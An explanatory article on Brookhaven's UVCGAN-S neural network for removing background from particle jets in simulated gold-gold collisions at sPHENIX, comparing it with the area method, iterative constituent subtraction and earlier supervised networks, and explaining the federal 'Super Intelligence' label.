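# Brookhaven's self-learning method for separating particle jets from background in heavy-ion collisions

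## What Brookhaven announced and the physics behind it

On 13 November 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Upton, New York, announced a neural network that separates particle jets from background in heavy-ion collision data. A jet is a narrow spray of particles that comes from a single energetic quark or gluon. The background consists of the many low-energy particles from the rest of the collision that land in the same region of the detector. Physicists want to isolate the jet because they use its energy and shape to study the quark-gluon plasma, a hot, dense matter of free quarks and gluons that exists for an instant when heavy atomic nuclei collide.

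Brookhaven National Laboratory announced the method in a press release, *Super Intelligence Method Learns on Its Own to Single Out Jet Signals* (2026). The laboratory says the network picks out jets more effectively than conventional methods and learns without prelabeled examples. The evidence is in a research paper by Go, Torbunov and colleagues (2025), *Robust and Generalizable Background Subtraction on Images of Calorimeter Jets*. The paper describes the network, called UVCGAN-S, and compares it with two standard ways of removing the background. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Brookhaven, five in the physics department and four in computational science. The other two are at Columbia University and the University of Colorado Boulder.

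All the tests in the paper use simulated collisions. The team added a simulated jet to a simulated background, gave the network the sum, and compared the two images it returned with the originals. This check is only possible in simulation, because in a real collision nobody knows what the jet would have looked like without the background. The network beat the older methods most clearly on wide, low-momentum jets.

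### Heavy-ion collisions and the plasma

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by the strong force, which gluons carry. In ordinary matter, quarks and gluons are never seen alone, only inside composite particles called hadrons. At a high enough temperature, hadrons dissolve into quark-gluon plasma, in which quarks and gluons move freely. The whole universe was in this state about a microsecond after the Big Bang, which is why Chu (2026) calls it the first fluid in *Pinning down the structure of quark-gluon plasma, the universe’s first fluid*.

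Brookhaven made the plasma at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) by colliding two beams of heavy ions, atomic nuclei without their electrons, at close to the speed of light. Go and colleagues simulated collisions of gold nuclei, which each have 197 nucleons (protons and neutrons), at 200 GeV for each colliding pair of nucleons. A GeV is a billion electronvolts, slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, so each pair collides with about a hundred times the energy equivalent of its mass.

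Nuclei that collide more squarely produce more plasma and debris. In a grazing collision only their edges overlap, while in a central, or nearly head-on, collision most of the nucleons take part and the background is largest. Physicists rank collisions by this overlap. Go and colleagues drew all their backgrounds from the "most central 10%", which makes the test a hard one.

RHIC completed operations in early 2026, but physicists are still analysing its data. In September, for instance, Brookhaven National Laboratory published *RHIC Reports New Data from High-density Nuclear Matter* (2026), which describes an unexpected dip in particle momentum measurements. Because RHIC will produce no more collisions, any further gain in the precision of its jet measurements has to come from better analysis, including better removal of the background.

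### How a jet forms and what the plasma does to it

The plasma lasts too briefly for anyone to send a beam through it from outside, so the probe has to come from the collision itself. Jets serve this purpose well. Occasionally two partons (quarks or gluons), one from each nucleus, hit each other hard and fly off sideways at high momentum. Each radiates gluons, which split in turn, and the resulting shower of partons condenses into hadrons that reach the detector as a jet. Bossi (2026), in *Recent jet measurements at the LHC*, a talk to RHIC's users in May, points out that the hard collision happens before the plasma has formed. The parton therefore has to cross the plasma that forms around it.

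As a quark or gluon crosses the plasma, it loses energy, and the internal structure of its jet changes. Physicists call this jet quenching. James Bjorken raised the possibility in 1982, and by Bossi's timeline the first experimental results in favour of it came from RHIC in 2001, in measurements of single high-momentum hadrons. In 2010, the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva observed it directly with whole jets, finding pairs whose momenta did not balance.

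Physicists use collisions between single protons as a reference for what jets look like without the plasma. Heavy-ion collisions yield fewer jets at a given momentum than physicists would expect from the proton collisions. This is because jets lose energy in the plasma, and high-momentum jets are so much rarer than low-momentum ones that too few drop to a given momentum to replace those that fall below it. The energy inside the surviving jets is also distributed differently, and the plasma responds to the jets' passage.

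The number of missing jets indicates roughly how much energy the plasma takes, but it is a poor guide to how the plasma takes it, because different mechanisms can produce the same total loss. A parton might lose energy through many small interactions with a smooth fluid, or it might occasionally strike a compact, particle-like lump inside the plasma and bounce off at a large angle. These would leave different patterns of energy within the jet. Bossi lists whether the plasma contains such lumps as an open question, and Chu reports new theoretical work on the closely related question of how the fluid pushes and pulls a particle that crosses it at nearly the speed of light. Physicists can test these ideas only if the jet's structure survives the removal of the background.

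Jets in heavy-ion collisions tend to look narrower than those in proton collisions, but much of this difference may come from how jets are selected rather than from the plasma squeezing them. How much energy a jet loses depends on its structure. If wide jets lose more, they fall below the minimum momentum for the analysis, leaving the narrow ones in the sample. Bossi showed a measurement that supports this explanation, using jets that recoil from a photon. A photon crosses the plasma almost undisturbed, so physicists can use its momentum to estimate roughly what the jet's momentum was at the start. The narrowing was absent when the sample included jets with as little as 40% of the photon's momentum, but appeared when the analysts required 80%, which kept mainly jets that had lost less energy.

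So the jets that the plasma has changed most tend to end up at low momentum, where the background is largest relative to the jet. Bossi also raised the puzzle of why experiments at RHIC and the LHC report similar degrees of jet suppression although the two colliders' plasmas are very different. She asked whether sPHENIX, RHIC's newest experiment and the one for which the Brookhaven team built its network, could help explain this.

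### How sPHENIX records a collision as an image

The sPHENIX detector surrounds the point where the beams cross. It has a tracking system for charged particles, a 1.4-tesla magnet, and several layers of calorimeters, which absorb particles and measure the energy they deposit. An electromagnetic calorimeter mainly catches photons and electrons, while an inner and an outer hadronic calorimeter catch hadrons. Go and colleagues use only the calorimeters.

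Two angles fix a position on the detector. The azimuth, φ, runs around the beam like the hours on a clock face. The pseudorapidity, η, measures how far a direction leans towards the beam. If θ is the angle between a particle's path and the beam, then

$$\eta = -\ln \tan(\theta/2).$$

A particle that leaves at right angles to the beam has η = 0. At η = 1, the angle to the beam is about 40 degrees, and η grows without limit as the path approaches the beam line. Physicists prefer η to the angle because collisions produce particles fairly evenly across η, and differences in η stay nearly the same when the whole collision moves along the beam.

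The team divided this surface into cells, called calorimeter towers, about 0.1 wide in each coordinate, and added up the energy from all the calorimeter layers in each tower. With 64 towers around the beam and 24 along it, a collision becomes an image of 1,536 pixels, where each pixel's value is the energy in one tower. The image is like the cylindrical detector cut lengthwise and laid flat, so its two edges in φ are adjacent in the detector.

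Physicists usually describe a jet by its transverse momentum, pT, the part of its momentum at right angles to the beam. The incoming nuclei have almost no pT, so a particle's pT must come from the collision. For a tower with energy E, pT is E/cosh η if one ignores the particles' masses. This equals E at η = 0 and is smaller than E in directions closer to the beam.

A jet has no sharp edge, and the analyst has to decide how far out to collect energy. The jet radius, R, sets this limit. The distance between two points on the image is

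$$\Delta R = \sqrt{(\Delta\eta)^2 + (\Delta\phi)^2},$$

and a jet of radius R takes in roughly everything within that distance of its axis. Go and colleagues used radii from 0.2 to 0.5. The choice is a compromise. A small radius misses energy that the shower has thrown wide, including some of what the plasma has pushed outwards. A large one lets in more background, and the contamination grows with the area, as R². By simple geometry a jet with R = 0.2 covers about 13 towers and one with R = 0.5 about 79, so the wider jet has some six times as much background to remove.

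Jets still have to be found in the image, and for this the team used anti-kT, a clustering algorithm from 2008 that is a common choice in the field. It starts from a list of objects, here the towers, and computes two kinds of distance:

$$d_{ij} = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{p_{T,i}^2}, \frac{1}{p_{T,j}^2}\right)\frac{\Delta R_{ij}^2}{R^2}, \qquad d_{iB} = \frac{1}{p_{T,i}^2}.$$

The first applies to each pair of objects and the second to each object by itself. At each step, the algorithm finds the smallest value on the whole list. If it belongs to a pair, the algorithm merges the two into one object. If it belongs to a single object, that object is a finished jet and leaves the list. The process repeats until no objects are left.

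Since pT is in the denominator, energetic objects have the smallest distances, and the algorithm handles them first. With R = 0.4, a 20 GeV tower and a 1 GeV tower that lie 0.2 apart have a distance of 0.000625. Two 1 GeV towers only 0.1 apart have a distance of 0.0625, a hundred times as large. The weak towers therefore join the strong one before they join each other, and the jet grows outwards from its energetic core into a nearly round patch.

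The jet-finding algorithm works well in proton collisions, but in a central gold collision every tower near the jet's core also contains background, which the algorithm adds to the jet. It also groups leftover patches of background into "jets" that did not come from an energetic parton. The background varies between collisions and from place to place within each one, so a fixed correction cannot remove it.

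### From poster to press release

The work was public well before the press release of November 2026. *sPHENIX Novel Jet Background Subtraction and Full Detector Simulation* (Go, 2025), a poster for a conference in Frankfurt on 6–12 April 2025, presented the approach as a translation between images of heavy-ion and proton-proton collisions. Go and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 27 October 2025. Li (2026) included the method in a talk on 24 March 2026, *sPHENIX novel use of generative AI for physics measurements*, alongside two other uses of generative AI at sPHENIX: a fast collision simulator and a model for reconstructing particle tracks.

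### The label "Super Intelligence"

In the release, Brookhaven National Laboratory calls the network a "Super Intelligence (SI) approach". Among AI researchers, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, which UVCGAN-S is not. The network takes in an image of 1,536 pixels and returns two more of the same size.

The wording most likely comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It covers press statements, websites and reports, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The order defines the new term as whatever US law already defines as AI. According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence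 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The White House says it made the change because the new name better reflects what the technology can do.

Brookhaven has also used the label for different work. Three weeks after the order, it published *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026), about superconducting chips for monitoring fusion reactors. The change is incomplete, since the jet release also refers to the team's "new AI approach" and the laboratory's overview page is still titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Giella found the same mixture at the Energy Department, which announced awards for twelve "Super Intelligence" research projects, half of them with "AI" in their names.

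The paper calls the method "unsupervised generative learning", a more informative term that also explains the release's claim that the method "learns on its own". The network trains on three collections of images: jets alone, backgrounds alone, and the two combined. Go and colleagues call the training unsupervised because the collections don't include a record of which jet or background belongs to which combined image. People still have to assemble the collections and know what is in each.

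## Subtracting the background without machine learning

The two standard methods need no training images. Both estimate the average background in the collision and subtract it. The area method subtracts it from each finished jet, and Iterative Constituent Subtraction (ICS) subtracts it from the individual towers. Go and colleagues used both as baselines for their network.

### The area method

If the background were perfectly even, its contribution to a jet would be its density times the jet's area. The area method subtracts exactly this:

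$$p_T^{\text{corrected}} = p_T^{\text{raw}} - \rho A,$$

where ρ is the background's transverse momentum per unit area of the image and A is the area of the jet. Area here is in units of η times φ, so a tower covers 0.01 and a circle of radius R covers πR².

To measure A, the analyst scatters "ghosts" evenly over the image before running the jet-finding algorithm. Ghosts are artificial particles with so little momentum that they don't affect which jets form. If each ghost stands for an area of 0.01 and a jet collects 79 of them, the jet's area is 0.79.

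To estimate ρ, the analyst runs a second algorithm, kT, on the same event. It merges weak objects first, whereas anti-kT starts from the strong ones, and it divides the background into patches of reasonable size. (Anti-kT would leave many jets with tiny areas, which distort the estimate.) Each patch i has a transverse momentum and an area, and ρ is the median of their ratios:

$$\rho = \underset{i}{\text{median}}\left\{\frac{p_{T,i}}{A_i}\right\}.$$

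The median keeps real jets from inflating the estimate. Suppose five patches have densities of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 150 GeV per unit area, and the last is high because it contains a jet. The mean is 84, but the median is 70, close to the other four patches' average of 67.5.

Cacciari, Rojo and colleagues (2010), in *Jet Reconstruction in Heavy Ion Collisions*, tested the method on simulated gold collisions at RHIC's energy. With anti-kT jets, the corrected momentum was right to within about 1 GeV on average. They estimated ρ from patches near each jet because the background changes across the detector. But a reliable median needs many patches, and they estimated that a jet with R = 0.4 needs a surrounding region with an area of about 4, eight times its own. Even a "local" ρ is therefore an average over a large part of the image.

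### A worked example

If a central gold collision leaves 1,000 GeV of transverse energy in the calorimeters, that energy is spread over |η| < 1.1 and the full circle in φ, an area of 2.2 × 2π, or about 13.8. (For a tower, transverse energy is practically the same as pT.) The density ρ is therefore about 72 GeV per unit area. A jet with R = 0.5 contains about 57 GeV of background, and one with R = 0.2 contains about 9 GeV.

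The total of 1,000 GeV is a round, illustrative figure. It fits the plots in a July lecture by Go (2026), *Generative AI for High Energy Nuclear Physics*, where the axis for the total in simulated central collisions runs from about 800 to 1,400 GeV. Measurements of real collisions suggest a slightly higher total. In *Measurement of the transverse energy density in Au+Au collisions*, the sPHENIX Collaboration (2025) found about 3.5 GeV per unit of η for each pair of nucleons that take part in the most central collisions. With about 175 pairs, and calorimeters that register about 90% of the energy, the total would be roughly 1,200 GeV, with 68 GeV of it under the wide jet.

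Suppose the background under a 30 GeV jet with R = 0.5 is 7 GeV above its average of 57 GeV. The raw momentum is 30 + 57 + 7 = 94 GeV. The area method subtracts 57 GeV and returns 37 GeV, which is 23% too high. If the background is 7 GeV below average instead, the result is 23 GeV.

The 7 GeV is also illustrative, but realistic. In the simulations of Cacciari and colleagues, the background within one event varied by about 8 GeV for a patch of unit area, which scales to about 7 GeV for R = 0.5. Go's lecture also included plots of this variation from *Effectiveness of denoising diffusion probabilistic models for fast and high-fidelity whole-event simulation* (Torbunov, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Their axes run from 3.5 to 7 GeV for squares of 7 × 7 towers and from 6 to 12 GeV for squares of 11 × 11. The jet's area is between the areas of these squares.

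The table repeats the calculation for other radii, assuming the fluctuation grows in proportion to R. The last column is for a jet of 14 GeV, the lowest momentum in the tests by Go and colleagues.

| Jet radius | Average background | Illustrative fluctuation | 30 GeV jet after subtraction | Error at 30 GeV | Error at 14 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 GeV | 2.8 GeV | 27–33 GeV | 9% | 20% |
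| 0.3 | 20 GeV | 4.2 GeV | 26–34 GeV | 14% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 36 GeV | 5.6 GeV | 24–36 GeV | 19% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57 GeV | 7 GeV | 23–37 GeV | 23% | 50% |

### Why fluctuations survive

If B is the actual background under a jet, the area method leaves an error of B − ρA. A more accurate ρ doesn't help, because ρ describes the whole event (or a large region of it), while B depends on which background particles landed within that jet.

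Mengel, Steffanic and colleagues (2024), in *Multiplicity Based Background Subtraction for Jets in Heavy Ion Collisions*, give an approximate formula for how much B varies:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N\sigma_{p_T}^2 + N\langle p_T\rangle^2 + 2N^2\langle p_T\rangle^2\sum_n v_n^2}.$$

N is the average number of background particles in the jet's area, and ⟨pT⟩ and σ_pT are the mean and standard deviation of their transverse momenta. The first term arises because some particles have more momentum than others, and the second because the number of particles varies by chance. The third comes from flow, in which the plasma pushes more particles out in some directions around the beam than in others. The coefficients v_n measure the strength of this unevenness.

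Chance variation in the number of particles is a large effect on its own. The most central gold collisions produce about 687 charged particles per unit of η, so about 86 land in a circle with R = 0.5. That number typically varies by its square root, about 9. At roughly 0.5 GeV per particle, this is a variation of nearly 5 GeV, not counting neutral particles.

N grows with the jet's area, so the first two terms produce a spread proportional to R, while the flow term produces one proportional to R². The fluctuations therefore affect wide jets most. They also affect low-momentum jets strongly, because the spread in GeV doesn't depend on the jet's momentum and so is a larger fraction of a weak jet. A 7 GeV fluctuation is 35% of a 20 GeV jet. For comparison, *Measurement of dijet transverse momentum imbalance and azimuthal acoplanarity in p+p collisions* (2026) reports that sPHENIX has a resolution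 of 23% for jets near 20 GeV in proton collisions, where there is little background.

Fluctuations can also look like jets. The image has the area of about 18 circles with R = 0.5. If 7 GeV is the standard deviation and the distribution is bell-shaped, about one circle in 44 has at least 14 GeV more than the average. About one in every two or three events would then contain a "14 GeV jet" that is only background. The true rate is probably higher, because the jet-finding algorithm picks out peaks.

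In the multiplicity method, Mengel and colleagues estimate how many of a jet's particles are background and subtract the average momentum of a background particle for each one. This removes the second and third terms of the formula. But the analyst needs a model of how many particles belong to the jet itself, and an image of tower energies doesn't contain a particle count.

### Iterative Constituent Subtraction

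ICS removes background from the towers before the jet-finding algorithm runs. It builds on constituent subtraction, which Berta, Spousta and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Particle-level pileup subtraction for jets and jet shapes* to correct a jet's momentum and its inner structure together. Berta, Masetti and colleagues (2019), in *Pileup and Underlying Event Mitigation with Iterative Constituent Subtraction*, added the repeated passes. The procedure is as follows:

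1. Estimate ρ and cover the image with ghosts. This time each ghost has a real momentum, equal to ρ times the area it stands for.
2. For every pair of a tower i and a ghost k, calculate the distance $D_{ik} = p_{T,i}^{\alpha}\,\Delta R_{ik}$, and sort the pairs from smallest to largest.
3. Work down the list, leaving out pairs that are farther apart than a limit, ΔRmax. For each pair, subtract the smaller of the two momenta from both, so that either the tower or the ghost drops to zero.
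4. Add up the momentum left in the ghosts, spread it over the whole event, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Run the jet-finding algorithm on the towers that remain.

With ρ at 72 GeV, the average background in one tower is 0.72 GeV. Suppose each tower has one ghost at its centre, and two neighbouring towers have 1.5 and 0.3 GeV. The first tower drops to 0.78 GeV. The second drops to zero and leaves 0.42 GeV in its ghost. The procedure can then subtract that 0.42 GeV from the first tower, which leaves the first tower with 0.36 GeV.

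Go and colleagues used two iterations, with ΔRmax = 0.3 and α = 1. Setting α to 1 makes the procedure subtract background from weak towers first, which makes sense because an energetic tower is more likely to belong to a jet. For example, a 1 GeV tower 0.2 from a ghost has D = 0.2, while a 10 GeV tower 0.1 from a ghost has D = 1, so the weak tower comes first although it is farther away.

Without the limit on distance, ghosts in a sparse patch have nothing nearby to cancel, so they cancel momentum from a distant jet. Berta and colleagues found that this left jets with much too little momentum. A tight limit, however, leaves some background behind. In their simulations of overlapping proton collisions, each extra collision added about 900 MeV per unit area, and a single pass with a limit of 0.25 left about 80 MeV of it. The second pass is meant to remove this remainder, and for jets with R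 = 1.0 it improved the precision of momentum and mass by 5–10% over a single pass.

Berta and colleagues did not test ICS on heavy-ion collisions, and they advised experiments to find their own settings. For R = 0.4, they preferred a limit of 0.2 in the first pass and 0.1 in the second. *Modification of jet-energy flow in heavy-ion collisions* (2026), which applies constituent subtraction to lead collisions, tuned the limit to each jet radius to avoid removing too much or too little. More tuning might therefore improve the ICS baseline in the Brookhaven comparison, but it would not add information about where the background fluctuated.

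### How a jet's structure can be wrong when its momentum is right

The area method corrects a jet's total momentum but doesn't determine which towers contained the background. ICS corrects each tower, but it assumes the same average background density everywhere. Its errors can cancel in the jet's total momentum but add up in measurements of the jet's structure.

Suppose a 30 GeV jet has all its energy in one central tower. Two small patches, 0.4 from the centre on opposite sides, each have 1.5 GeV more background than average. Other patches, 0.2 from the centre and at right angles to the first two, have a combined 3 GeV less than average. The total background is exactly average, so the area method returns the correct 30 GeV. In ICS, the ghosts in the sparse patches have 3 GeV left over. The excess patches are beyond the ghosts' 0.3 limit, so the ghosts remove the 3 GeV from the jet's core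 instead, leaving 27 GeV in the core and 3 GeV at a distance of 0.4.

The total is still 30 GeV, but the jet now looks wider. Its girth, the average distance of its momentum from the axis, has risen from 0 to 0.04, and its mass from 0 to almost 4 GeV. In *UVCGAN-S*, a talk about the network, Li lists mass and girth among the quantities that the standard methods distort even when they get the average momentum right. This matters because physicists might also expect the plasma to widen jets.

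### The perpendicular-cone method

When measuring a jet's structure, analysts can also sample the background from elsewhere in the same event. In the perpendicular-cone method, they draw two circles, called cones, one on each side of the jet and a quarter-turn from it around the beam. An energetic parton usually recoils against another on the opposite side of the detector, so the regions halfway between them should contain few particles from either. *Probing jet evolution with charged energy correlators in small systems* (2026) describes the method for proton–lead collisions, where every particle inside cones of R = 0.4 counts as background.

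The analyst rotates these particles onto the jet to estimate what the background added. The study measures energy correlators, which are sums over all pairs of particles in a jet, so the contamination consists of pairs with one or two background particles. Pairing the jet's particles with the rotated ones estimates the pairs with one background particle, and pairing the rotated particles with each other estimates the pairs with two. But the jet already contains some background, so the first estimate also includes pairs with two background particles. The analyst estimates this excess using pairs with one particle from each cone, and adds it back to avoid subtracting those pairs twice.

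The method has a bias at low momentum. In *Data driven approach to background subtraction for jet substructure measurements*, Varga reports that recent studies found leftover errors in jet structure there, and proposes multiplying the background estimate by a simple correction factor. Varga says the corrected result again agrees with the known truth, which is called closure.

*Energy-energy correlators in p-Pb collisions at √s_NN = 5.02 TeV* (2026) points out that the cones are a good substitute only if the background is symmetric around the beam. In gold collisions, flow breaks this symmetry. Elliptic flow, one of the main kinds, makes the background peak on two opposite sides and dip a quarter-turn away, so when the jet is on a peak, both cones are in the dips. In the central gold collisions that Cacciari and colleagues simulated, the elliptic flow coefficient was 1.7%, which raises and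 lowers the background density by about 3.4%. If a jet on a peak had 57 GeV of background, the cones would give an estimate about 4 GeV too low. These errors average out over jets in all directions, but remain for any single jet.

### Why physicists still use these methods

An analyst can check every step of the standard methods by hand, and if a result looks wrong, there are only a few quantities to examine. The methods also need no training, so they can't pick up a bias from simulated training jets. They work well for small jets, which contain little background, and both methods did well at R = 0.2 in the Brookhaven tests.

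Mengel and colleagues note that physicists usually prefer the area method for low-momentum jets. Iterative methods can suppress fluctuations by estimating the background locally and requiring a jet to contain energetic particles, but at low momentum that requirement can bias the selection of jets. The area method introduces less bias but leaves larger fluctuations and more false jets.

Experiments can also correct for the fluctuations afterwards by unfolding, a statistical procedure that uses the known smearing to estimate the true distribution from the measured one. *Medium modification of the shape of small-radius jets in central Pb-Pb collisions* (2018) placed simulated jets in real lead collisions and compared them before and after subtraction. Differences remained with both constituent subtraction and an area-based method, and were corrected by unfolding. Unfolding is harder to do reliably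 when the smearing is large, because low-momentum jets are so common that even a small share of them, shifted to higher momentum, can outnumber the rarer jets there. It also corrects only the distribution of many jets, not the momentum of any single one.

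## Training a network on known answers, and the bias this can cause

The area method and ICS subtract averages, so neither corrects for the actual amount of background under a particular jet. The jet's own particles partly indicate this amount, because most background particles have little momentum, while a real jet usually has a few energetic ones. A patch with many low-momentum particles and no energetic ones is therefore probably mostly background.

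Physicists have trained neural networks to use such clues since the 1990s. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts the weights using inputs that each come with the correct answer. For background subtraction, the procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate a jet and record its true momentum, y.
2. Embed the jet in a background event.
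3. Run the jet-finding algorithm on the sum, and make a list of measurements, x, of the jet it finds. These might include its raw momentum and the number of particles in it.
4. Give x to the network, compare its output f(x) with y, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Repeat this for a large number of jets.

A common measure of the error is the average of (f(x) − y)² over the training jets. The function that makes this as small as possible is

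$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\,y \mid x\,],$$

the average true momentum of the training jets that have the measurements x. Suppose half of these jets have 20 GeV and half have 26 GeV. The network then returns 23 GeV, which is the best single answer if real jets come in the same proportions. If three quarters of the real jets with those measurements have 26 GeV, the right average is 24.5 GeV, but the network still returns 23 GeV.

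### From a neural filter to real collisions

In 1993, seven years before RHIC's first collisions, Dong and Gyulassy's *Neural Filters for Jet Analysis* proposed a very simple network. It discarded every particle below 2 GeV, sorted the rest by energy, and returned a weighted sum of their energies plus a constant. When three particles remained, the trained weights were 1.01, 1.02 and 0.96, and the constant was 2.67 GeV. Particles of 12, 8 and 5 GeV therefore gave a jet energy of 27.75 GeV. In effect, the network added up the energies of the remaining particles and used the constant to account for the average energy of the discarded ones.

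For 30 GeV jets, the network returned 28.9 GeV on average, with a spread of about 2.3 GeV. But the test used jets without any background, so it measured only how well the network compensated for the particles it had discarded.

In *Machine Learning based jet momentum reconstruction in heavy-ion collisions* (2018), Haake and Loizides gave a network much more information, including the jet's raw momentum, the area method's corrected momentum, four measures of the jet's shape, the number of particles, and the momenta of the ten most energetic particles. They embedded simulated proton-collision jets in a random background resembling that of central lead collisions. The known answer was the raw momentum times the fraction that came from the jet's own particles. For example, if the raw momentum was 80 GeV and 60% of it came from those particles, the answer was 48 GeV.

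For jets of 40–60 GeV with R = 0.4, the network's errors had a spread of 3.5 GeV, compared with 7.8 GeV for the area method. Linear regression, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, gave a spread of 4.2 GeV. Most of the improvement therefore came from the extra information about each jet, not from the network's complexity.

The ALICE experiment at the LHC then used this approach on real lead collisions. The ALICE Collaboration (2023), in *Measurement of the radius dependence of charged-particle jet suppression in Pb–Pb collisions*, found that the approach roughly halved the spread of the errors. This allowed the collaboration to measure jets with R = 0.6 in central collisions down to 40 GeV, counting only charged particles. It trained the network on jets from simulated proton collisions, reasoning that the plasma changes a jet's core only mildly. It also studied how much this choice affected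 the result and included the effect in its systematic uncertainty.

It was still unclear what such a network did with its inputs. Mengel, Steffanic and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning Methods Applied to Jet Background Subtraction*, trained a similar network for gold and lead collisions, with eleven inputs, and then looked for a short formula that reproduced its outputs. They used symbolic regression, in which a program generates many formulas, keeps and modifies the most accurate ones, and penalises long ones. At both collision energies and for every jet radius they tried, the best formula had the form

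$$p_T^{\text{corrected}} = p_T^{\text{raw}} - C_1(N - C_2),$$

where N is the number of particles in the jet. C₁ was close to the average momentum of a background particle, and C₂ to the number of particles that belong to the jet itself. The network had therefore learned something close to the multiplicity method. After unfolding, both the network and the multiplicity method gave stable results to at least 10 GeV lower than the area method.

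### The bias on quenched jets

The formula also suggests how the network could go wrong. Suppose a 20 GeV jet has 8 particles and is mixed with 55 background particles of 0.5 GeV each. The raw momentum is 47.5 GeV and N is 63. With C₁ = 0.5 GeV and C₂ = 8, the formula subtracts 27.5 GeV and returns the correct 20 GeV. Now suppose the plasma has spread the same 20 GeV over 10 particles. N rises to 65, and the formula subtracts 28.5 GeV and returns 19 GeV because it treats the two extra jet particles as background. The area method doesn't count particles, so it would still return 20 GeV.

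An error of 1 GeV can greatly change the jet count because low-momentum jets are much more common than high-momentum ones. If, for example, the number of jets falls as the eighth power of momentum, measuring every jet 1 GeV too low reduces the number found at 20 GeV by about a third. A physicist would wrongly attribute that reduction to the plasma.

Stewart and Putschke (2024), in *Neural network biased corrections*, measured this effect in a simulation of central gold collisions at RHIC's energy. They trained five networks on ordinary, unquenched jets with R = 0.4. All five received the quantities that the area method uses: raw momentum, jet area and background density. One received only these. Three others each received one more kind of information: the number of particles, the momenta of the ten most energetic particles, or the angularity, which measures how widely the jet's momentum spreads.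 The last received everything.

The extra information helped on ordinary jets. For mid-range momenta, the network with all the inputs had a spread of about 4.3 GeV, while Stewart and Putschke give about 8 GeV for the background fluctuations that limit the area method.

They then ran the networks on quenched jets. Simulating a jet's path through a realistic, expanding plasma takes a lot of computing, so they did it for only 31,000 jets. For the full measurement they used several million jets that had crossed a uniform "brick" of plasma. A brick 3.5 femtometres thick, a few times the width of a proton, changed the jets about as much as the realistic plasma did.

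They measured the nuclear modification factor, the number of jets at a given momentum divided by the number physicists would expect from proton collisions. A value of 1 means the plasma has no effect. The true value in the simulation was about 0.7. The area method and the network given only that method's inputs both came close to this. The other four networks gave values 18% to 47% too low. An error of 47% would turn 0.7 into about 0.37, so the plasma would seem to remove about 63% of the jets at that momentum instead of 30%.

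The network that used the number of particles had the largest error, as one would expect from Mengel and colleagues' formula. The one that used angularity had the smallest error of the four. Stewart and Putschke think this is because a jet that radiates extra gluons in the plasma keeps much of their momentum inside its radius, so its angularity changes less.

The bias remained in these results even after unfolding. Stewart and Putschke worked out the smearing from simulated ordinary jets, as experiments usually do. If quenched jets are smeared differently, the unfolding applies the wrong correction.

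They also found a bias unrelated to quenching. The training jets had momenta between 0 and 60 GeV, so the network never returned a value outside that range. It therefore tended to overestimate momenta near 0 GeV and underestimate those near 60 GeV, where its estimates were 2.5 GeV too low on average.

The size of the bias in a real measurement is uncertain. The simulation left out the detector and the plasma's response to the jet, and it used only the most energetic jet in each event, which probably makes the effect of quenching look smaller. But Mengel and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that quenching adds only about 0.5 to 1 particle to a jet, which they convert to an uncertainty of 0.25–0.5 GeV. An error of that size would remove roughly 10–18% of the jets at 20 GeV, given the steeply falling spectrum above. This is less than most of the errors in the simulation, but still large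 for a measurement of how many jets are missing.

Haake and Loizides found only a small bias when they tested their network on quenched jets, but they had switched off the part of the simulation that tracks plasma particles that the jet knocks loose. They also warned that even a small shift could change the number of jets near 20 GeV by up to about 20%.

### Training on quenched jets

The obvious remedy is to include quenched jets in the training. Li, Du and Cao (2024), in *Jet momentum reconstruction in the QGP background with machine learning*, tried this for lead collisions at the LHC. They trained one network on ordinary jets, one on jets from a simulation of quenching, and one on both. The table gives the results for jets of 20–140 GeV with R = 0.4. A negative error means the method subtracted too much.

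| Method | Average error, quenched jets | Spread, quenched jets | Average error, ordinary jets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ordinary jets | −4.8 GeV | 5.9 GeV | −0.5 GeV |
| Network trained on quenched jets | −0.9 GeV | 4.5 GeV | +2.9 GeV |
| Network trained on both | −2.0 GeV | 4.8 GeV | +0.4 GeV |
| Area method | −3.9 GeV | 9.0 GeV | – |
| Constituent subtraction | +0.2 GeV | 8.4 GeV | – |

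Training on quenched jets removed most of the bias, which came mainly from plasma particles the jet disturbed. It also gave the smallest spread, although constituent subtraction had the smallest average error.

The last column shows that the network trained on quenched jets subtracted too little background from ordinary jets, by 2.9 GeV on average. Real heavy-ion collisions contain jets that have lost a lot of energy and jets that have lost very little, in proportions that nobody knows exactly. Training on both kinds reduces the error on ordinary jets but brings back some of the bias on quenched ones.

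The quenched jets used for training and testing in this test also came from the same simulation. If the real plasma changes jets differently, the error could be larger. Stewart and Putschke point out that the reasoning is circular, since an analyst has to assume an amount of quenching to measure it. They suggest that analysts try several assumptions and, if none is clearly more likely, report the range of results without a central value. They also suggest using networks for the more modest task of recognising false jets that consist only of background. Experiments have an almost unlimited supply of real background for training such a network.

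### Why a single number is not enough

All the networks so far return one number per jet, its corrected momentum. This is enough to count jets but not to study their structure. Suppose one 30 GeV jet has all its energy in a single tower, while another has 15 GeV in each of two towers that are 0.4 apart. A perfect network would return 30 GeV for both, even though the first has a girth of 0 and almost no mass, while the second has a girth of 0.2 and a mass of about 6 GeV.

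A physicist could train a second network to return the girth and a third to return the mass, but every new quantity would need its own training, and the results might be inconsistent with each other. A network that returns an image of the jet avoids this, because the physicist can calculate any quantity from the image. Such a network can also subtract the background before the jet-finding algorithm runs, as ICS does, which can help the algorithm identify and locate jets more accurately.

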